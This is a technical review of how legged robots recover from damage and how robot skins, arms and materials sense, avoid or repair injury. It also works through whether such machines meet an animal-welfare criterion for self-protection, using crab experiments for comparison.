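Training involves two networks, an actor that controls the robot and a critic that estimates how well the robot is doing. The critic receives the true condition of every motor, which only a simulation can supply, and condenses what it receives into 32 numbers, *r*. The actor receives only three successive sets of sensor readings, taken a fiftieth of a second apart, and also produces 32 numbers, *r̂*. Training penalises the average of (*r̂* − *r*)², so the actor learns to estimate *r* from its sensor readings. After training, the robot uses only the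 actor.

The policy needs very little history. Going from one set of readings to two gave the largest improvement, and adding more made little difference. Presumably a dead motor shows up almost at once, because the joint doesn't go where the policy sends it.

In simulation, a dead knee motor often made Kyon switch to walking on three legs. With a dead hip motor, it could still use the affected leg for balance. Knee faults were generally the hardest to handle. Gravina and colleagues then tested the real robot on flat ground, and it kept walking when the motor in one rear knee lost power.

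The researchers chose not to reward the robot for using the faulty leg in any particular way. They note that others have penalised contact between an impaired leg and the ground. A robot trained that way would hold up its leg much as a dog holds up a sore paw, but only because its designers had added the penalty to make training more stable. The penalty does not depend on whether contact would harm the leg.

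The most striking results come from faults absent from training. Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025), in *LocoFormer*, trained a single policy on about 100,000 randomly generated robots with two or four legs, some with wheels. Its memory can span about 18 seconds, compared with a few hundred milliseconds for earlier policies. They then ran it on real robots that it had not been trained on.

When researchers locked one knee of a four-legged robot, it tipped forwards, shifted its weight back and was walking on three legs after two or three seconds, although its training had included no three-legged robots. They also cut off its lower legs. It stepped on the spot for seven or eight seconds, then began swinging its thighs widely and walked on the stumps. When they locked the wheels of a wheeled robot, it started stepping, and when they unlocked them, it went back to rolling.

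The memory also carries over from one attempt to the next. Liu and colleagues ran a robot on two legs with no ankle motors, which leaves it very little time to regain its balance. It fell on its first attempt and walked steadily on its third. The network's weights did not change between attempts, but its input included the record of the earlier falls.

Such a policy is hard to class as either modelling its body or doing without a model. Liu and colleagues examined the network's internal activity as it controlled four types of simulated humanoid. The activity was similar at first, but within five seconds it had separated into a distinct cluster for each type. The network evidently picks up information about the body it controls. They didn't compare intact and damaged versions of the same body, so this doesn't show that the network registers where a fault is. Gravina's actor comes closer to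 doing that, because it is trained to reproduce a summary that includes which motor has failed.

There is much less evidence on humanoids. Liu's policy controlled two real humanoid robots, but the tests with locked or shortened legs were on four-legged and wheeled machines. Other researchers have started to work on two-legged walking with faults. *Residual Fault Adaptation for Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation Under Runtime Joint Faults* (2026), which concerns robot hands, cites one such method, TOLEBI, from 2026. The problem is harder on two legs because a robot that loses the use of one does not have three others to keep it stable.

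### Searching only in simulation

Farghdani and Chhabra (2025), in *Evolutionary Gait Reconfiguration in Damaged Legged Robots*, avoid risky tests on the damaged robot by searching for a new gait entirely in a simulation of the damaged body. Unlike with Cully's robot, the program starts with a list of exactly which legs are missing, and the six-legged robot tries nothing out before it walks. The method could be combined with another from Farghdani's group, which identifies lost legs but does not search for a new gait.

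The program first chooses an order for the legs that keeps at least three feet on the ground. With one leg missing, the others move in two pairs and then one alone. With two missing, they move one at a time. Next, it adjusts 14 numbers: two for the position of each foot, plus the length and height of the stride. It starts with 30 random candidates and improves them for up to 60 generations. To make a new candidate, it moves an old one towards the best so far, adds a fraction of the difference between two others and mixes the result with the old one. The new candidate replaces the old one if its score is at least as high. The score is

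*y*² / (1 + *x*² + 10ψ² + 100Δφ² + 100Δθ²)

where *y* is the distance forwards, *x* the sideways drift, ψ the angle through which the robot has turned, and Δφ and Δθ the largest sideways and front-to-back tilts. A gait that goes far but makes the body rock therefore scores badly.

The whole process took less than an hour. With one middle leg missing, the robot's usual gait had moved it 27 cm forwards in a test and turned it by 64°. The new gait moved it 67 cm and turned it by 13°. With a corner leg missing, the robot had fallen over using its usual gait, but it travelled 70 cm with the new one. With two legs missing, it travelled 53 cm in one case and 28 cm in the other. The real robot did somewhat worse than the simulated one, which Farghdani and Chhabra attribute partly to a simplified treatment of friction.

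### A better final gait, but not always a better recovery

A robot that tests gaits in the field moves badly during the tests, and each test starts wherever the last one left the robot. In *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage*, Kim (2026) therefore measures the quality of the final gait separately from that of the whole recovery.

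Kim simulated a six-legged robot in 108 tasks. They combined three kinds of damage (a lost leg, a lost lower leg and a leg with locked joints) with three legs, two levels of friction, two moments of damage and three random sets of gaits. The simulation never put the robot back in a standard position between tests. Each stretch of walking got a score from 0 to 1 that combined speed, straightness, energy use and steadiness. The final score, *q*, came from three seconds of walking with the chosen gait. The overall score was

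[*q*₁ + … + *q*ₖ + (11 − *k*) × *q*] / 11

where *q*₁ to *q*ₖ are the average scores during the *k* tests, of which there could be at most ten. If a robot scores 0.3 in each of ten tests and then 0.6 with its final gait, its overall score is 0.33. A robot that never searches and keeps limping along at 0.4 scores 0.4 overall, although it ends up with the worse gait.

The results were similar with locked joints. Kim's method raised the final score by 0.098 compared with a robot that kept its old gait, but lowered the overall score by 0.035, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Across all 108 tasks, the final score rose by 0.086, while the overall score barely changed.

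Kim also compared the method with a simplified version of Cully's. Kim's method tries to predict how a gait will hold up over repeated use and avoids gaits whose predictions are uncertain. Its final score was 0.106 higher, and the share of tasks in which it ended with a nearly useless gait was 28 percentage points lower. Some of the gain may come from information about which leg is damaged, which Kim's method uses and the simplified version of Cully's did not have. Scores after the loss of a whole or lower leg remained low. In 25 of the 36 tasks of each kind, Kim's method stopped after a single test, so its results depended mostly on a good first guess.

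### What is still hard

A fall can damage a robot further, but these programs mostly don't account for that risk. When Cully's robot flips over, its camera gives meaningless distances, and the program records those below zero or above two metres as zero. A fall then counts the same as a gait that goes nowhere. Cully and colleagues ran their larger comparisons in simulation partly because so many physical tests would have repeatedly worn out or broken the robot. Liu's policy can use a fall to improve the next attempt, but the robot still has to survive the fall. Gravina and colleagues leave it to future work to combine walking with a fault and getting up after a fall.

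Partial damage is difficult because the rest of the limb may help or get in the way. Farghdani and Chhabra treat a partly damaged leg as a missing one, assume the robot can hold it clear of the others, and leave partial damage to later work. In Kim's simulations, a robot that kept its old gait did about as badly after losing a lower leg as after losing the whole leg. Cully's robot coped well with a shortened leg, probably because its map included gaits that used the leg a little.

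Most researchers also test one fault at a time. Gravina and colleagues trained their policy with a single failing joint per run, though they cite earlier work on several simultaneous faults in one or two legs. In *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (2026), a four-legged robot that loses the use of both hind legs has to drag its body along. Farghdani and Chhabra's method needs at least two working legs on each side.

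According to *FT-WBC* (2026), earlier methods handle a limited range of predefined faults and aim only to keep the robot moving. If a legged robot has an arm, a failed leg motor can disrupt the arm's work even when the robot stays upright, because the legs have to shift the body to extend the arm's reach.

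## Robots that sense injury, shield a part or mend it

Gait recovery keeps a robot moving but does not protect or repair the broken leg. Other machines come closer to tending and guarding a wound, because they pull away from harmful contact, become more sensitive after a cut, or close a hole in their own skin. Many papers about these machines use the word "pain", nearly always for a signal that crosses a threshold and triggers a movement the designers chose.

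### An arm that withdraws by degrees

Engineers had put much more work into protecting people from robots than into protecting the robots. Kuehn and Haddadin (2016) tried to address this in *An Artificial Robot Nervous System To Teach Robots How To Feel Pain*. Despite the title, they deal only with the nerve signals that may lead to pain, which they distinguish from the emotional experience of it.

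They begin with an imaginary skin, 2 cm thick, full of simulated nerve cells that either fire or stay silent. The number that fire depends on how much skin an object squeezes. For a ball of radius *R* pressed to a depth δ in the top layer, it is

*r* = ρ × πδ(2*R*δ − δ²)

where ρ is the density of the cells, 10 million per cubic metre. A ball with a radius of 10 cm sets off about 6 cells at a depth of 1 mm and about 25 at 2 mm. Other counts represent the speed of the contact, the stress on the skin and how often the contact repeats.

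Kuehn and Haddadin sort contacts with their robot arm into four classes of "pain", modelled on a scale that doctors use with patients. The arm's joints behave like springs. Apart from terms for damping and gravity, each motor applies a force of *K* × (*q*ₜ − *q*) plus an extra push, where *q* is the joint's angle, *q*ₜ is the angle it should hold and *K* is the joint's stiffness. Greater stress on the skin moves *q*ₜ further from the object, repeated contact raises *K*, and a deep or fast contact increases the push.

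| Class | Trigger | What the arm does | When it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No contact, or a soft one | Holds its position against the disturbance | When the contact ends |
| Light | Contact that might harm the arm or interrupt its task | Moves away smoothly | Returns after the contact ends |
| Moderate | A strong collision | Moves away faster and further | Returns after the contact ends, but more slowly |
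| Severe | A collision that may have damaged the arm | Abandons the task and goes limp, supporting only its own weight | When a person intervenes |

In the experiment, a person pressed a fingertip sensor on a real robot arm with varying force, and the arm responded according to the class. It also backed away from a cup of boiling water by turning every joint 5°, then waited four seconds before returning.

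Nothing in the experiment damaged the arm. The "pain" classes are based on the force of a contact, not the damage it does, so a hard but harmless blow could make the arm go limp, while a crack that grew slowly through wear would trigger no response. The responses to light and moderate "pain" are like a hand jerking off a hot stove. Going limp is a little like resting after an injury, but the whole arm goes limp wherever the blow landed.

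*Improving Robot Motor Learning with Negatively Valenced Reinforcement Signals* notes that roboticists have typically borrowed only reflexes from the pain system. It describes an earlier robot whose response lasted somewhat longer than a reflex. After hitting an obstacle, the robot moved away and avoided the coordinates of the collision until a simulated pain signal had died down. It stored the collision's location in the room, but guarding an injury requires information about its location on the body.

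### A robot that learns what hit it

Feng and Zeng (2022), in *A brain-inspired robot pain model based on a spiking neural network*, thought that Kuehn and Haddadin had produced only an avoidance response. They wanted a robot with a "human-like pain capacity", and they based its "pain" on errors of prediction. Their program calculates

*F* = (*s*ᵥ − *ŝ*ᵥ)² + (*s*ₚ − *ŝ*ₚ)² + (*b* − *b̂*)²

Here *s*ᵥ is the position of the robot's hand in the camera image, *s*ₚ is the set of joint angles, and *b* is the program's estimate of the body's current state. Hats mark the program's predictions, and *b̂* is predicted from the previous state and the last command. The body is normal when *F* is zero. When *F* is above zero, a group of simulated nerve cells fires, a state Feng and Zeng call Robot Pain. The self-modelling robots detect damage in much the same way.

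Feng and Zeng simulated injury to avoid breaking their robot, a small humanoid called Nao. They counted its left arm as healthy when straight and injured when bent, and had the program ignore the elbow sensor. When a black object bent the elbow, the hand was no longer where the program predicted, and the robot said "OUCH!" It said "OUCH!" again in another test, when the object hit the arm and the program stopped carrying out commands, as if the motors had failed. The signal repeats with each new set of sensor readings, ten times a second, for as long as the mismatch lasts.

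The robot also learns from these episodes. If the cells that respond to the black object fire shortly before the "pain" cells, the connection between them grows by 0.5 × e^(−*t*/10), where *t* is the gap in milliseconds. If they fire in the opposite order, the connection weakens. After training, the sight of the object alone makes the "pain" cells fire, and the robot moves its arm away. The robot learns only the link between the object and the signal, because Feng and Zeng programmed the avoidance movement.

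To support their analogy with the brain, they compare their network's activity with that of an earlier model of the anterior cingulate cortex, a brain region involved in pain. Activity in both rises when a prediction begins, rises again when the feedback contradicts it, and then falls to zero. This is weak evidence for anything like human pain, because the earlier model was about predicting rewards, and almost any program that checks its predictions would show the same pattern. The camera faults that raise a self-model's error would presumably make this robot say "OUCH!" too. The robot also does nothing to help the "injured" arm, such as holding it still or using the other one.

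### Skins that grow more sensitive after a cut

*Self‐Powered Neuromorphic Touch Sensors Based on Triboelectric Devices*, a 2026 review, lists four features that an artificial nociceptor should copy. The device should respond only above a threshold, keep responding while the harm continues, and return to normal afterwards. After an injury, its threshold should fall and its response should grow stronger, just as a sunburnt shoulder hurts under a shirt that would normally cause no pain.

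Many engineers build such devices from memristors, components whose resistance depends on the current that has already passed through them. John, Tiwari and colleagues (2020), in *Self healable neuromorphic memtransistor elements for decentralized sensory signal processing in robotics*, used a related component with a third terminal. They counted an output of 3.3 milliamps as pain. About fifty 1-volt pulses did not raise the output to that level. After a three-second shock of 2.25 volts, which stood for an injury, the same pulses did so within 20. The heightened response fades over several minutes, and a voltage in the opposite direction can cancel it sooner. John's group calls both processes "healing", although the shock had not broken anything.

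The group then connected 16 of these devices to a robot arm, along with 16 others that learn associations. When a sensor touched something sharp, the arm pulled away. After training, the system could recognise the harmful contact even if an artificial nociceptor had failed. The movement is still a reflex, but some of its triggers are learned.

Designers also choose the level at which "pain" begins. One widely used threshold for pressure on an artificial skin is 150 kilopascals (kPa). *A Bioinspired Perceptual Sensor for Spatiotemporal Decoding of Haptic and Pain Stimuli*, published in 2026, describes a sensor for artificial limbs whose "pain" begins at 12.8 kPa, less than a tenth of that. Its designers chose this threshold because the sensor's electronic component begins to retain a trace of the stimulus there, regardless of whether that pressure would harm the limb.

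Li, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Bio‐Inspired Multi‐Mode Pain‐Perceptual System (MMPPS) with Noxious Stimuli Warning, Damage Localization*, went further by cutting their skin with a scalpel. The skin contains a pressure sensor and a damage sensor, and both share a circuit with a memristor. The combined resistance, *R*, follows the ordinary rule for components connected side by side:

1/*R* = 1/*R*ₚ + 1/*R*ₘ + 1/*R*ₛ

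where *R*ₚ belongs to the pressure sensor, *R*ₘ to the memristor and *R*ₛ to the damage sensor. The program treats any value of *R* below 2.9 kilohms as pain. In intact skin, *R*ₘ and *R*ₛ are in the millions of ohms and hardly affect the sum, so *R* is almost the same as *R*ₚ. That is 12 kilohms when nothing touches the skin, and it falls to 2.9 at a pressure of 150 kPa.

A cut bursts tiny droplets of liquid metal in the damage sensor. The metal runs together and conducts electricity, so *R* drops sharply and the program pulls the finger away. A strong current then breaks the metal path so that the sensor can detect another cut, and a voltage switches the memristor to about 4.1 kilohms. After that, a touch of 1.5 kPa lowers *R*ₚ to about 9.9 kilohms, which is enough to bring *R* down to 2.9 kilohms. The memristor's resistance slowly climbs back, and twelve hours after the cut it takes a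 touch of 40 kPa to bring *R* that low.

Li's group mounted the skin on the index finger of a robot hand and pulled on the bent finger with a rubber ring. Before the cut, the finger straightened to escape when the ring was 22.2 cm long. Minutes after the cut, it straightened at 14.8 cm, and twelve hours later at 20.6 cm.

This finger comes closer to guarding than any other machine in this section. Real damage triggers the change, which affects the damaged finger and lasts for hours. But the protection fades as the memristor's resistance drifts, even if the cut is still open. Li's group expects the scheme to suit self-healing skins, where the fading could be made to match the skin's recovery.

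The finger also has only one response, which is to straighten when pressed, and the hand does not shift work to its other fingers. A crab that keeps a sore claw off the floor protects it before anything touches it, whereas Li's finger, like an injured squid, only becomes more reactive.

Fukagawa and Matsumoto (2026), in *Bio-Inspired Internal Representations of Tactile Sensation, Pain, and Damage for Artificial Skin*, detect damage with software instead of special components. They trained a neural network on 300 recordings of a hand touching an intact artificial skin. The program then scores new readings for touch, "pain" and damage. The pain score is high when a reading differs sharply from what the network learned, and the damage score is high when the difference persists.

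Each "painful" reading moves the skin's pain threshold halfway to its most sensitive setting. Each non-painful reading moves it back only 0.5% of the way to its least sensitive setting. Undoing half of the change therefore takes about 140 non-painful readings, so the skin becomes sensitive quickly and recovers slowly.

The program can register new damage only when it has also registered pain, which should prevent false alarms. Fukagawa and Matsumoto report no false alarms in their comparison with a simpler method. But in a separate test, they pressed hard on undamaged skin, and the program reported damage in 72 of 340 readings. It also missed some cuts 4.5 cm long. On a skin with a 3 cm cut, the program stopped reporting damage when the pain signal ended, although the cut was still there. These experiments tested the skin alone, without a robot that could act on the signals.

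In another skin, from City University of Hong Kong and the Southern University of Science and Technology, each patch sends out a regular signal. According to Electronics For You (2026), a cut stops the signal, which reveals which patch is damaged. A force above a threshold sends a signal straight to the motors, which pull the arm away. A person has to replace damaged patches, which *Biomimetic Tactile Systems of Electronic Skin*, a thesis on the project, compares to Lego because they are easy to swap.

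Park, Jeong and colleagues (2025) used a new kind of memristor to build a robot arm that learns to ignore harmless touches. It ignored about 71% of them while reacting to every electric shock it identified. An arm with simpler memristors ignored only 0.2% of the harmless touches. Park's memristor keeps its setting without power, which suits a robot that must remember what is safe. When an animal learns to ignore a harmless touch, that learning fades by itself, as does the tenderness around a healing wound.

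### Materials that close a cut

A robot can also be made of material that mends. In 2017 Seppe Terryn and colleagues in Brussels built a gripper, a hand and artificial muscles from a rubbery plastic whose chemical bonds break when heated and re-form as it cools. Mild heating closed cuts and punctures, and the parts recovered nearly all of their performance. The heat came from outside, and the robot did not detect the damage or start the repair.

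The devices made by John's group need no heating. They contain a gel of plastic and a liquid salt, soft enough to flow at room temperature. When the researchers made a cut 10 micrometres wide with a knife, the gel crept back across the gap and bonded to itself. After 24 hours, 19 of 20 damaged devices worked again. This repair needs no pain signal. It is unrelated to the "healing" of the pain threshold in the same devices, which means that the threshold returns to normal and can happen without a cut closing.

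How well a material appears to have healed depends on which property is measured. *Bioinspired soft robotics* (2023), a review, defines healing efficiency as a material's stiffness after healing divided by its stiffness before damage. By that measure, John's gel recovers almost completely, but the healed gel bears only 67% of the original load before it breaks and stretches only 27% as far.

Since John's work, researchers have continued to put self-healing materials into memory devices. *Flexible Neuromorphic Memristors*, a 2026 review, reports that a self-healing layer can stop tiny cracks from spreading when a device bends repeatedly, which also keeps its stored values stable.

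Some circuits keep working after a cut, even though the cut stays open. *Robust and Multifunctional Liquid-Metal Embedded Elastomers for Ultrastretchable Electronics* (2021) describes rubber containing droplets of liquid metal, which Eric Markvicka and colleagues used to carry power and data to a digital clock. When they cut and tore the rubber and removed pieces of it, droplets burst and joined to form new paths around the damage, and the clock kept running. This is compensation, as when a damaged robot changes its gait, but it happens inside a material.

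In 2025, Markvicka's group at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln presented an artificial muscle that uses the same effect. A puncture bursts the droplets in a layer of the muscle and creates a conducting path. The control system detects the path and sends a larger current through it. The path heats up and melts a layer of plastic, which flows together and seals the hole. A current then breaks up the path, as in Li's skin, so the muscle can detect the next puncture.

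This muscle senses an injury, acts on the injured spot and stops when the repair is done, so its behavior looks much like tending. It does not need a representation of where the puncture is, because the path forms at the puncture and the current heats whatever the path runs through. Like the swelling of a sprained ankle, the repair happens at the injury without being aimed there.

### A robot that tightens its own screws

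In 2019, Takayuki Murooka, Kei Okada and Masayuki Inaba of the University of Tokyo presented a robot that tightens loose screws in its own body. The robot, a PR2 with two arms and wheels, has to locate a screw before tightening it. Its designers gave it a computer drawing of its parts that includes the position of every screw. The program uses this drawing and the robot's joint angles to calculate where a screw is and how to bring a tool to it. If the robot can't reach the screw with its current grip on the screwdriver, the program plans a change of grip.

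The robot can't directly sense that a particular screw is loose. According to Robotics and Innovation's *Researchers teach robot how to repair itself*, it can detect a mismatch between its pose and its digital model, which suggests that something is wrong but doesn't show which screw to tighten. The robot can check its screws from time to time, or a person can point at the loose one and the program finds the screw closest to the finger (Boing Boing, 2019). A second robot would have to tighten any screws the first can't reach.

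To tighten a screw, the robot reaches for a particular place on its body and works on it, as an animal does when it licks a cut. However, the robot does this on a schedule or when someone points at a screw. It also uses the same skill to screw hooks onto itself so that it can carry more, as Ackerman describes in *Japanese Researchers Teaching Robots to Repair Themselves*. The program handles a repair and an added hook in the same way, much as a self-model treats a stick fixed to an arm like any other change. An animal tends a wound because it has been injured, whereas this robot would tighten a screw that was not loose if someone pointed at it.

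### Taking the load off a damaged part

Cully's robot used a broken leg less, as an animal guarding an injury would, but only because the gaits that relied on that leg were slow. A controller that guarded a joint would limit the load on it because it was damaged, even if the robot then did its task less well. Many motor controllers already do something related when they cut the current to an overheated motor and restore it as the motor cools. This limit has a clear start and end, but it protects a healthy motor from damage and does not spare an injured one.

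A standard technique for sharing work between joints could be turned to this purpose. An arm with more joints than a task requires can do the task in many ways, and a program can choose the one that minimises

*w*₁τ₁² + *w*₂τ₂² + … + *w*ₙτₙ²

where τ₁ is the turning force that joint 1 supplies and *w*₁ is a penalty for using that joint. In a simplified case, two joints have to supply 10 units of force between them. With equal penalties, each supplies 5. If the first joint is worn and its penalty is four times as high, the first supplies 2 and the second supplies 8. An engineer who tied the penalty to a measurement of wear would have a robot that spares a bad joint, although the good joint would then carry 60% more than before and might wear out sooner.

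To find out whether such sparing helps, an experimenter would have to damage two identical parts in the same way, let the robot spare only one, and compare them later. Li's group showed that a cut finger withdraws from a lighter pull, but did not test whether the skin lasts longer as a result, and the skin could not heal. The gel from John's group does heal, but the group reports no comparison between cut devices left at rest and cut devices kept in use.

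To combine the two inventions, an experimenter could cover two robot fingers with a gel that heals in a day, cut both, and lower the threshold for pulling away in only one. If the more sensitive finger pulled away in time and healed, while repeated pressing reopened the cut in the other, protecting the wound would have helped it heal.

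## How far the robots meet the criterion, clause by clause

The flexible self-protection criterion of Crump and colleagues has four requirements. There must be a noxious stimulus, the animal must represent where on its body the stimulus acted, its behaviour must protect that place, and the behaviour must be more flexible than a reflex.

On a loose reading, any damage to a robot's body counts as a noxious stimulus, so every broken robot satisfies that clause. A robot whose leg is sawn off would satisfy it even if nothing in the robot registered the cut. On a stricter reading, the robot must respond to harm in particular, rather than to any change at all. The stricter reading is the fair one, because crabs seem to meet it.

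The clearest evidence that they do comes from Barr and Elwood (2024), in *Effects of Acetic Acid and Morphine in Shore Crabs, Carcinus maenas*. They injected one hind leg of each of 96 crabs with either water or one of three strengths of acetic acid. None of the 24 crabs that got water rubbed the leg, held it up or shed it. Of the 72 that got acid, 25 rubbed it with the neighbouring legs, 24 held it up and 42 shed it. Every crab got an injection, so the needle can't explain the difference. At the weakest strength, 10 of 24 crabs rubbed the leg and only 2 shed it, while 20 of 24 shed it at each of the two higher strengths. Crabs often rubbed or raised the leg before shedding it, and some then spent about a minute rubbing the place where it had been.

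The table applies the four clauses to shore crabs and to each kind of robot.

| | Responds to harm | Represents the place | Protects the part | Varies beyond reflex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shore crabs | Yes. Acid and formalin have effects that water and seawater mostly lack. | Probably. They aim at the injected limb, but nobody has observed the representation itself. | Yes. They rub the limb, lift it or walk on it less. | Probably. One injury draws several responses, though a set of reflexes might do the same. |
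| Self-modelling robots | No. Any gap between prediction and reading will do, including one from an added stick. | Yes. Most store the changed limb or joint in a form a person can read. | No. They go on using the part wherever it helps the task. | Yes. Several find a new gait or plan for the changed body. |
| Robots that test gaits | No. A drop in speed starts the search, whatever caused it. | No. They store the speed of each gait, not which part broke. | No. They spare a broken leg only if using it is slow. | Yes. They abandon a gait that fails and try another. |
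| Learned walking policies | No. One adapts to locked wheels as it does to lost lower legs. | Partly. One estimates a summary that includes which motor has died. | No. Training rewards walking, not the leg's condition. | Yes. They change how they walk within seconds. |
| Pain-reflex arms | Partly. They respond to hard contact, which may do no damage. | Partly. Some register which region someone touched. | Briefly. They pull away or go limp. | Hardly. Designers fixed the response to each level of contact. |
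| Finger with a sensitised skin | Yes. A cut lowers the threshold for pulling away. | Partly. The circuit ties the change to the cut finger, but the hand makes no other use of it. | Yes. The finger escapes from a lighter pull for hours. | No. It can only straighten. |
| Self-sealing muscle | Yes. A puncture completes the circuit that starts the repair. | No. The heat arises at the hole without anything locating it. | In a sense. It mends the part but does not shield it. | No. Every puncture starts the same sequence. |
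| Screw-tightening robot | No. It works to a schedule or a pointing finger. | Yes. A drawing of its body gives the position of every screw. | In a sense. It maintains the part but does not spare it. | Partly. It changes its grip if it can't reach a screw. |

### A map that protects nothing

The self-modelling robots do best on the clause where the evidence from crabs is most indirect. Researchers infer that a crab represents the site of an injury because it rubs the injured leg. With a robot, an engineer can read in the program that the elbow is stuck at 90°, or draw the modelled body and see that one limb has shrunk. Crump and colleagues ask only for behaviour "likely to involve" a representation, so on this clause the robots provide better evidence than the crabs.

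The robot then uses its map to get on with its task and gives the damaged part no special treatment, as is true of damage recovery generally. Kriegman, Walker and colleagues (2019), in *Automated shapeshifting for function recovery in damaged robots*, pointed out that every earlier project had accepted the damaged body as fixed and looked for new ways to control it. They instead cut the legs off a simulated four-legged robot, kept its old control program, and used an evolutionary search to change the shape of what was left. The reshaped robot could even move faster than the intact one had. It was still compensating for the damage, since the search was for speed and would have reshaped the stumps in any way that produced it.

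Conversely, the pain-reflex robots protect themselves but hardly vary how they do it. Kuehn and Haddadin made their arm go limp after a severe collision to keep the damage from getting worse, which is a reason for guarding. But the whole arm goes limp, and in the same way every time.

Some newer machines vary their response more. *Design and Human Evaluation of Tactile Withdrawal Reflexes* (2026) describes a skin-covered arm whose withdrawal depends on how hard a person presses and on which region. The spinal frog similarly wipes its back and its belly differently. The study also suggests a reason for designers not to go further, since people who work beside these arms may prefer a predictable reflex to one that is truer to biology.

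The electronic skin from City University of Hong Kong comes closest to combining a map with a reflex. According to TechSpot, each sensor sends a signal that identifies that sensor, so the system can locate both hard presses and damaged patches. But the arm moves only in response to a hard press, not to damage. Whalen, a science journalist, adds that several touches at once can confuse the system.

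An engineer could probably build a robot that met all four clauses from existing parts. A self-model would locate the damage, a penalty on using the damaged joint would make the planner spare it, and a search like that of Cully and colleagues would supply the variety. The obstacle is that most robots would not benefit from sparing the joint.

### What resting a leg is worth

An example with invented numbers shows why. An animal walks at a speed of 1.0 when healthy and then hurts a leg. It can walk on the hurt leg at 0.7, or rest the leg and hobble at 0.4. Ten days of rest heal the leg completely.

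Over 100 days, walking on covers 100 × 0.7 = 70 units of distance. Resting first covers 10 × 0.4 + 90 × 1.0 = 94. Resting starts behind and catches up on day 20, when both have covered 14. In general, if healing takes *h* days, resting gives speed *r* and walking on gives speed *w*, resting is better once the animal has more than

*h* × (1 − *r*) / (1 − *w*)

days ahead of it. A milder injury raises the figure. If the animal could still walk at 0.95, it would need more than 120 days to make ten days' rest worthwhile. An insect with a week of adult life left would do better to walk on even with the worse injury, which may be one reason why some insects seem to ignore theirs.

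Now suppose that the leg belongs to a robot and can't heal. In 100 days, the robot covers 40 units if it rests the leg and 70 if it walks on it, and walking on it covers more over any length of time. Resting the leg would help only if it contributed to the repair. Even if a technician replaces the leg on day 10, a robot that kept walking on it has covered 97 units by day 100, compared with 94 for one that rested it.

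Guarding therefore suits bodies that heal, and most robots don't heal. Crabs do, and Barr and Elwood expected their crabs to regrow the legs they had shed when they moulted. A robot that shed a leg would not grow it back.

Engineers who work with self-healing materials have begun to recommend something like guarding. *Toward Autonomous Self‐Healing in Soft Robotics*, a review, advises that a damaged robot should usually switch to a healing state in which the wound stays closed and free of stress. It suggests that a robot able to locate the damage might take the load off that site alone. *Assisted damage closure and healing in soft robots* describes a bending actuator with built-in metal wires that pull a cut shut and then heat it until it heals. The actuator cannot yet detect the cut, and its designers left detection to later work.

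For now, people usually arrange the time a robot spends resting to heal. *Soft Self‐Healing Robot Driven by New Micro Two‐Way Shape Memory Alloy Spring* reports that researchers cut a small crawling robot in two with scissors and placed the halves together for 24 hours at room temperature. The robot moved at 21.6 cm a minute before the cut and 11.7 cm a minute afterwards, or 54% of its old speed. A day of healing is well worthwhile for a robot in two pieces, but for the leg in the example, healing to 54% would leave the robot slower than if it had walked on at 70%.

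### When use makes the damage worse

The calculation also assumes that walking on the leg does it no further harm. If the leg, left unhealed, would collapse after 30 days of use and strand the robot, the robot covers only 21 units by continuing to walk, compared with 40 if it rests. Continuing to walk is better again if the leg would last more than 57 days.

The robot usually can't tell which case it is in. Maass (2026) proves in *Nociception as a Control Primitive* that, in a simple model of wear, a body can learn how fast it wears only by wearing. His simulated agents get a signal that rises with the load on a worn part, and they use it to switch to gentler work. A simulated robot that lifts patients lasted 323 months with the signal and 51.5 months without it, although nothing in it healed.

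Maass finds that such a signal is worth having only when the individual can't predict the threat, can avoid it easily and would lose a lot by ignoring the threat. A simulated rover gained little from the signal because its wear followed directly from its load. Working cautiously from the start accounted for 181 of its 196 extra months.

Sparing a damaged part may also have to continue after the damage signal stops. Maass simulated 2,000 floor layers, whose knees wear out from kneeling. Those who worked at full effort lasted to an average age of 55.2. Those who felt the wear but forgot it by the next day gained one year, because they returned to the work each time it stopped hurting, an average of 6.6 times in a career. Those who remembered which work had hurt gained 4.4 years and never went back to work they had left.

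In robot experiments, researchers have mostly removed legs, locked joints or cut the power to motors. A missing leg can't get worse, so there is nothing left to guard. Even a robot programmed to guard an injury would have had no reason to do so.

### Tests that would tell guarding from compensation

A fair test needs damage that leaves something to protect, such as a cracked leg that still works normally but will crack further under load. A robot that only compensates should move as before, since its movements still have the expected results, while a robot that guards should use the leg less. The experimenter would count how often the robot puts weight on the cracked leg when it could use another, as the Vladivostok group counted the steps that crabs took on an injected claw.

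Experiments on animals suggest four further controls.

**Sham damage.** Gibbons and colleagues touched some bees with an unheated iron, and Barr and Elwood injected some crabs with water. For a robot, the experimenter would clamp the leg, run the saw beside it and restart the machine without cutting anything. Robot experiments also need a second sham, a harmless change such as fitting a slightly longer leg. A self-modelling robot would probably respond to the new leg and ignore a crack.

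Feng and Zeng ran only a sham, in effect, since the bent elbow that made their robot say "OUCH!" was harmless.

**Damage at another site.** The bees had a second antenna for comparison. With a robot, the experimenter should crack different legs in different trials, and the robot should spare whichever leg is cracked. One trial should damage a part that does no work, such as a cover panel. A robot that only compensates would not need to respond to that, but one that guards its damage might turn the panel away from an obstacle. The damage must also stay at the chosen site. Acid on a shore crab's eye probably ran down to its mouth, and a short circuit in one robot joint could disturb the next.

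**Blocking the damage signal.** Cuttlefish groom an arm that has been injected with acetic acid, and *Impact of Lidocaine on Pain-Related Grooming in Cuttlefish* reports that a local anaesthetic at the site greatly reduced this grooming. Morphine did not affect leg rubbing, lifting or shedding in Barr and Elwood's crabs, though it changed other behaviour. Morphine may not work as a painkiller in crabs, so the result is hard to interpret. Robots are easier to test because an experimenter can unplug the damage sensor, or stop the self-model from updating, without changing anything else. If the robot still favours the leg, the cause is mechanical, as with a limp that persists after a painkiller.

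**A reward for using the hurt part.** Hermit crabs left a shell they liked at an average shock of 17.7 volts and a less attractive one at 15.0. Crump and colleagues note that this difference is significant only on a lenient statistical test, and that the two shell types may conduct electricity differently. But a later study that used a constant 8-volt shock found that crabs were more reluctant to leave the better shells.

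The robot version would offer a shorter route that needs the cracked leg, and vary how much shorter the route is and how large the crack is. A guarding robot should refuse the route when it saves little, take it when it saves a lot, and require a larger saving when the crack is worse. A simple mechanism can produce a basic trade-off, since one particular nerve cell makes a nematode worm accept more danger when hungry. Crump and colleagues therefore look for evidence that harm and reward are weighed on a common scale. A robot's designers can write that scale in a single line. Maass scores his agents by their output minus a weight times the total damage signal, so the weight sets how much extra output justifies using a sore part.

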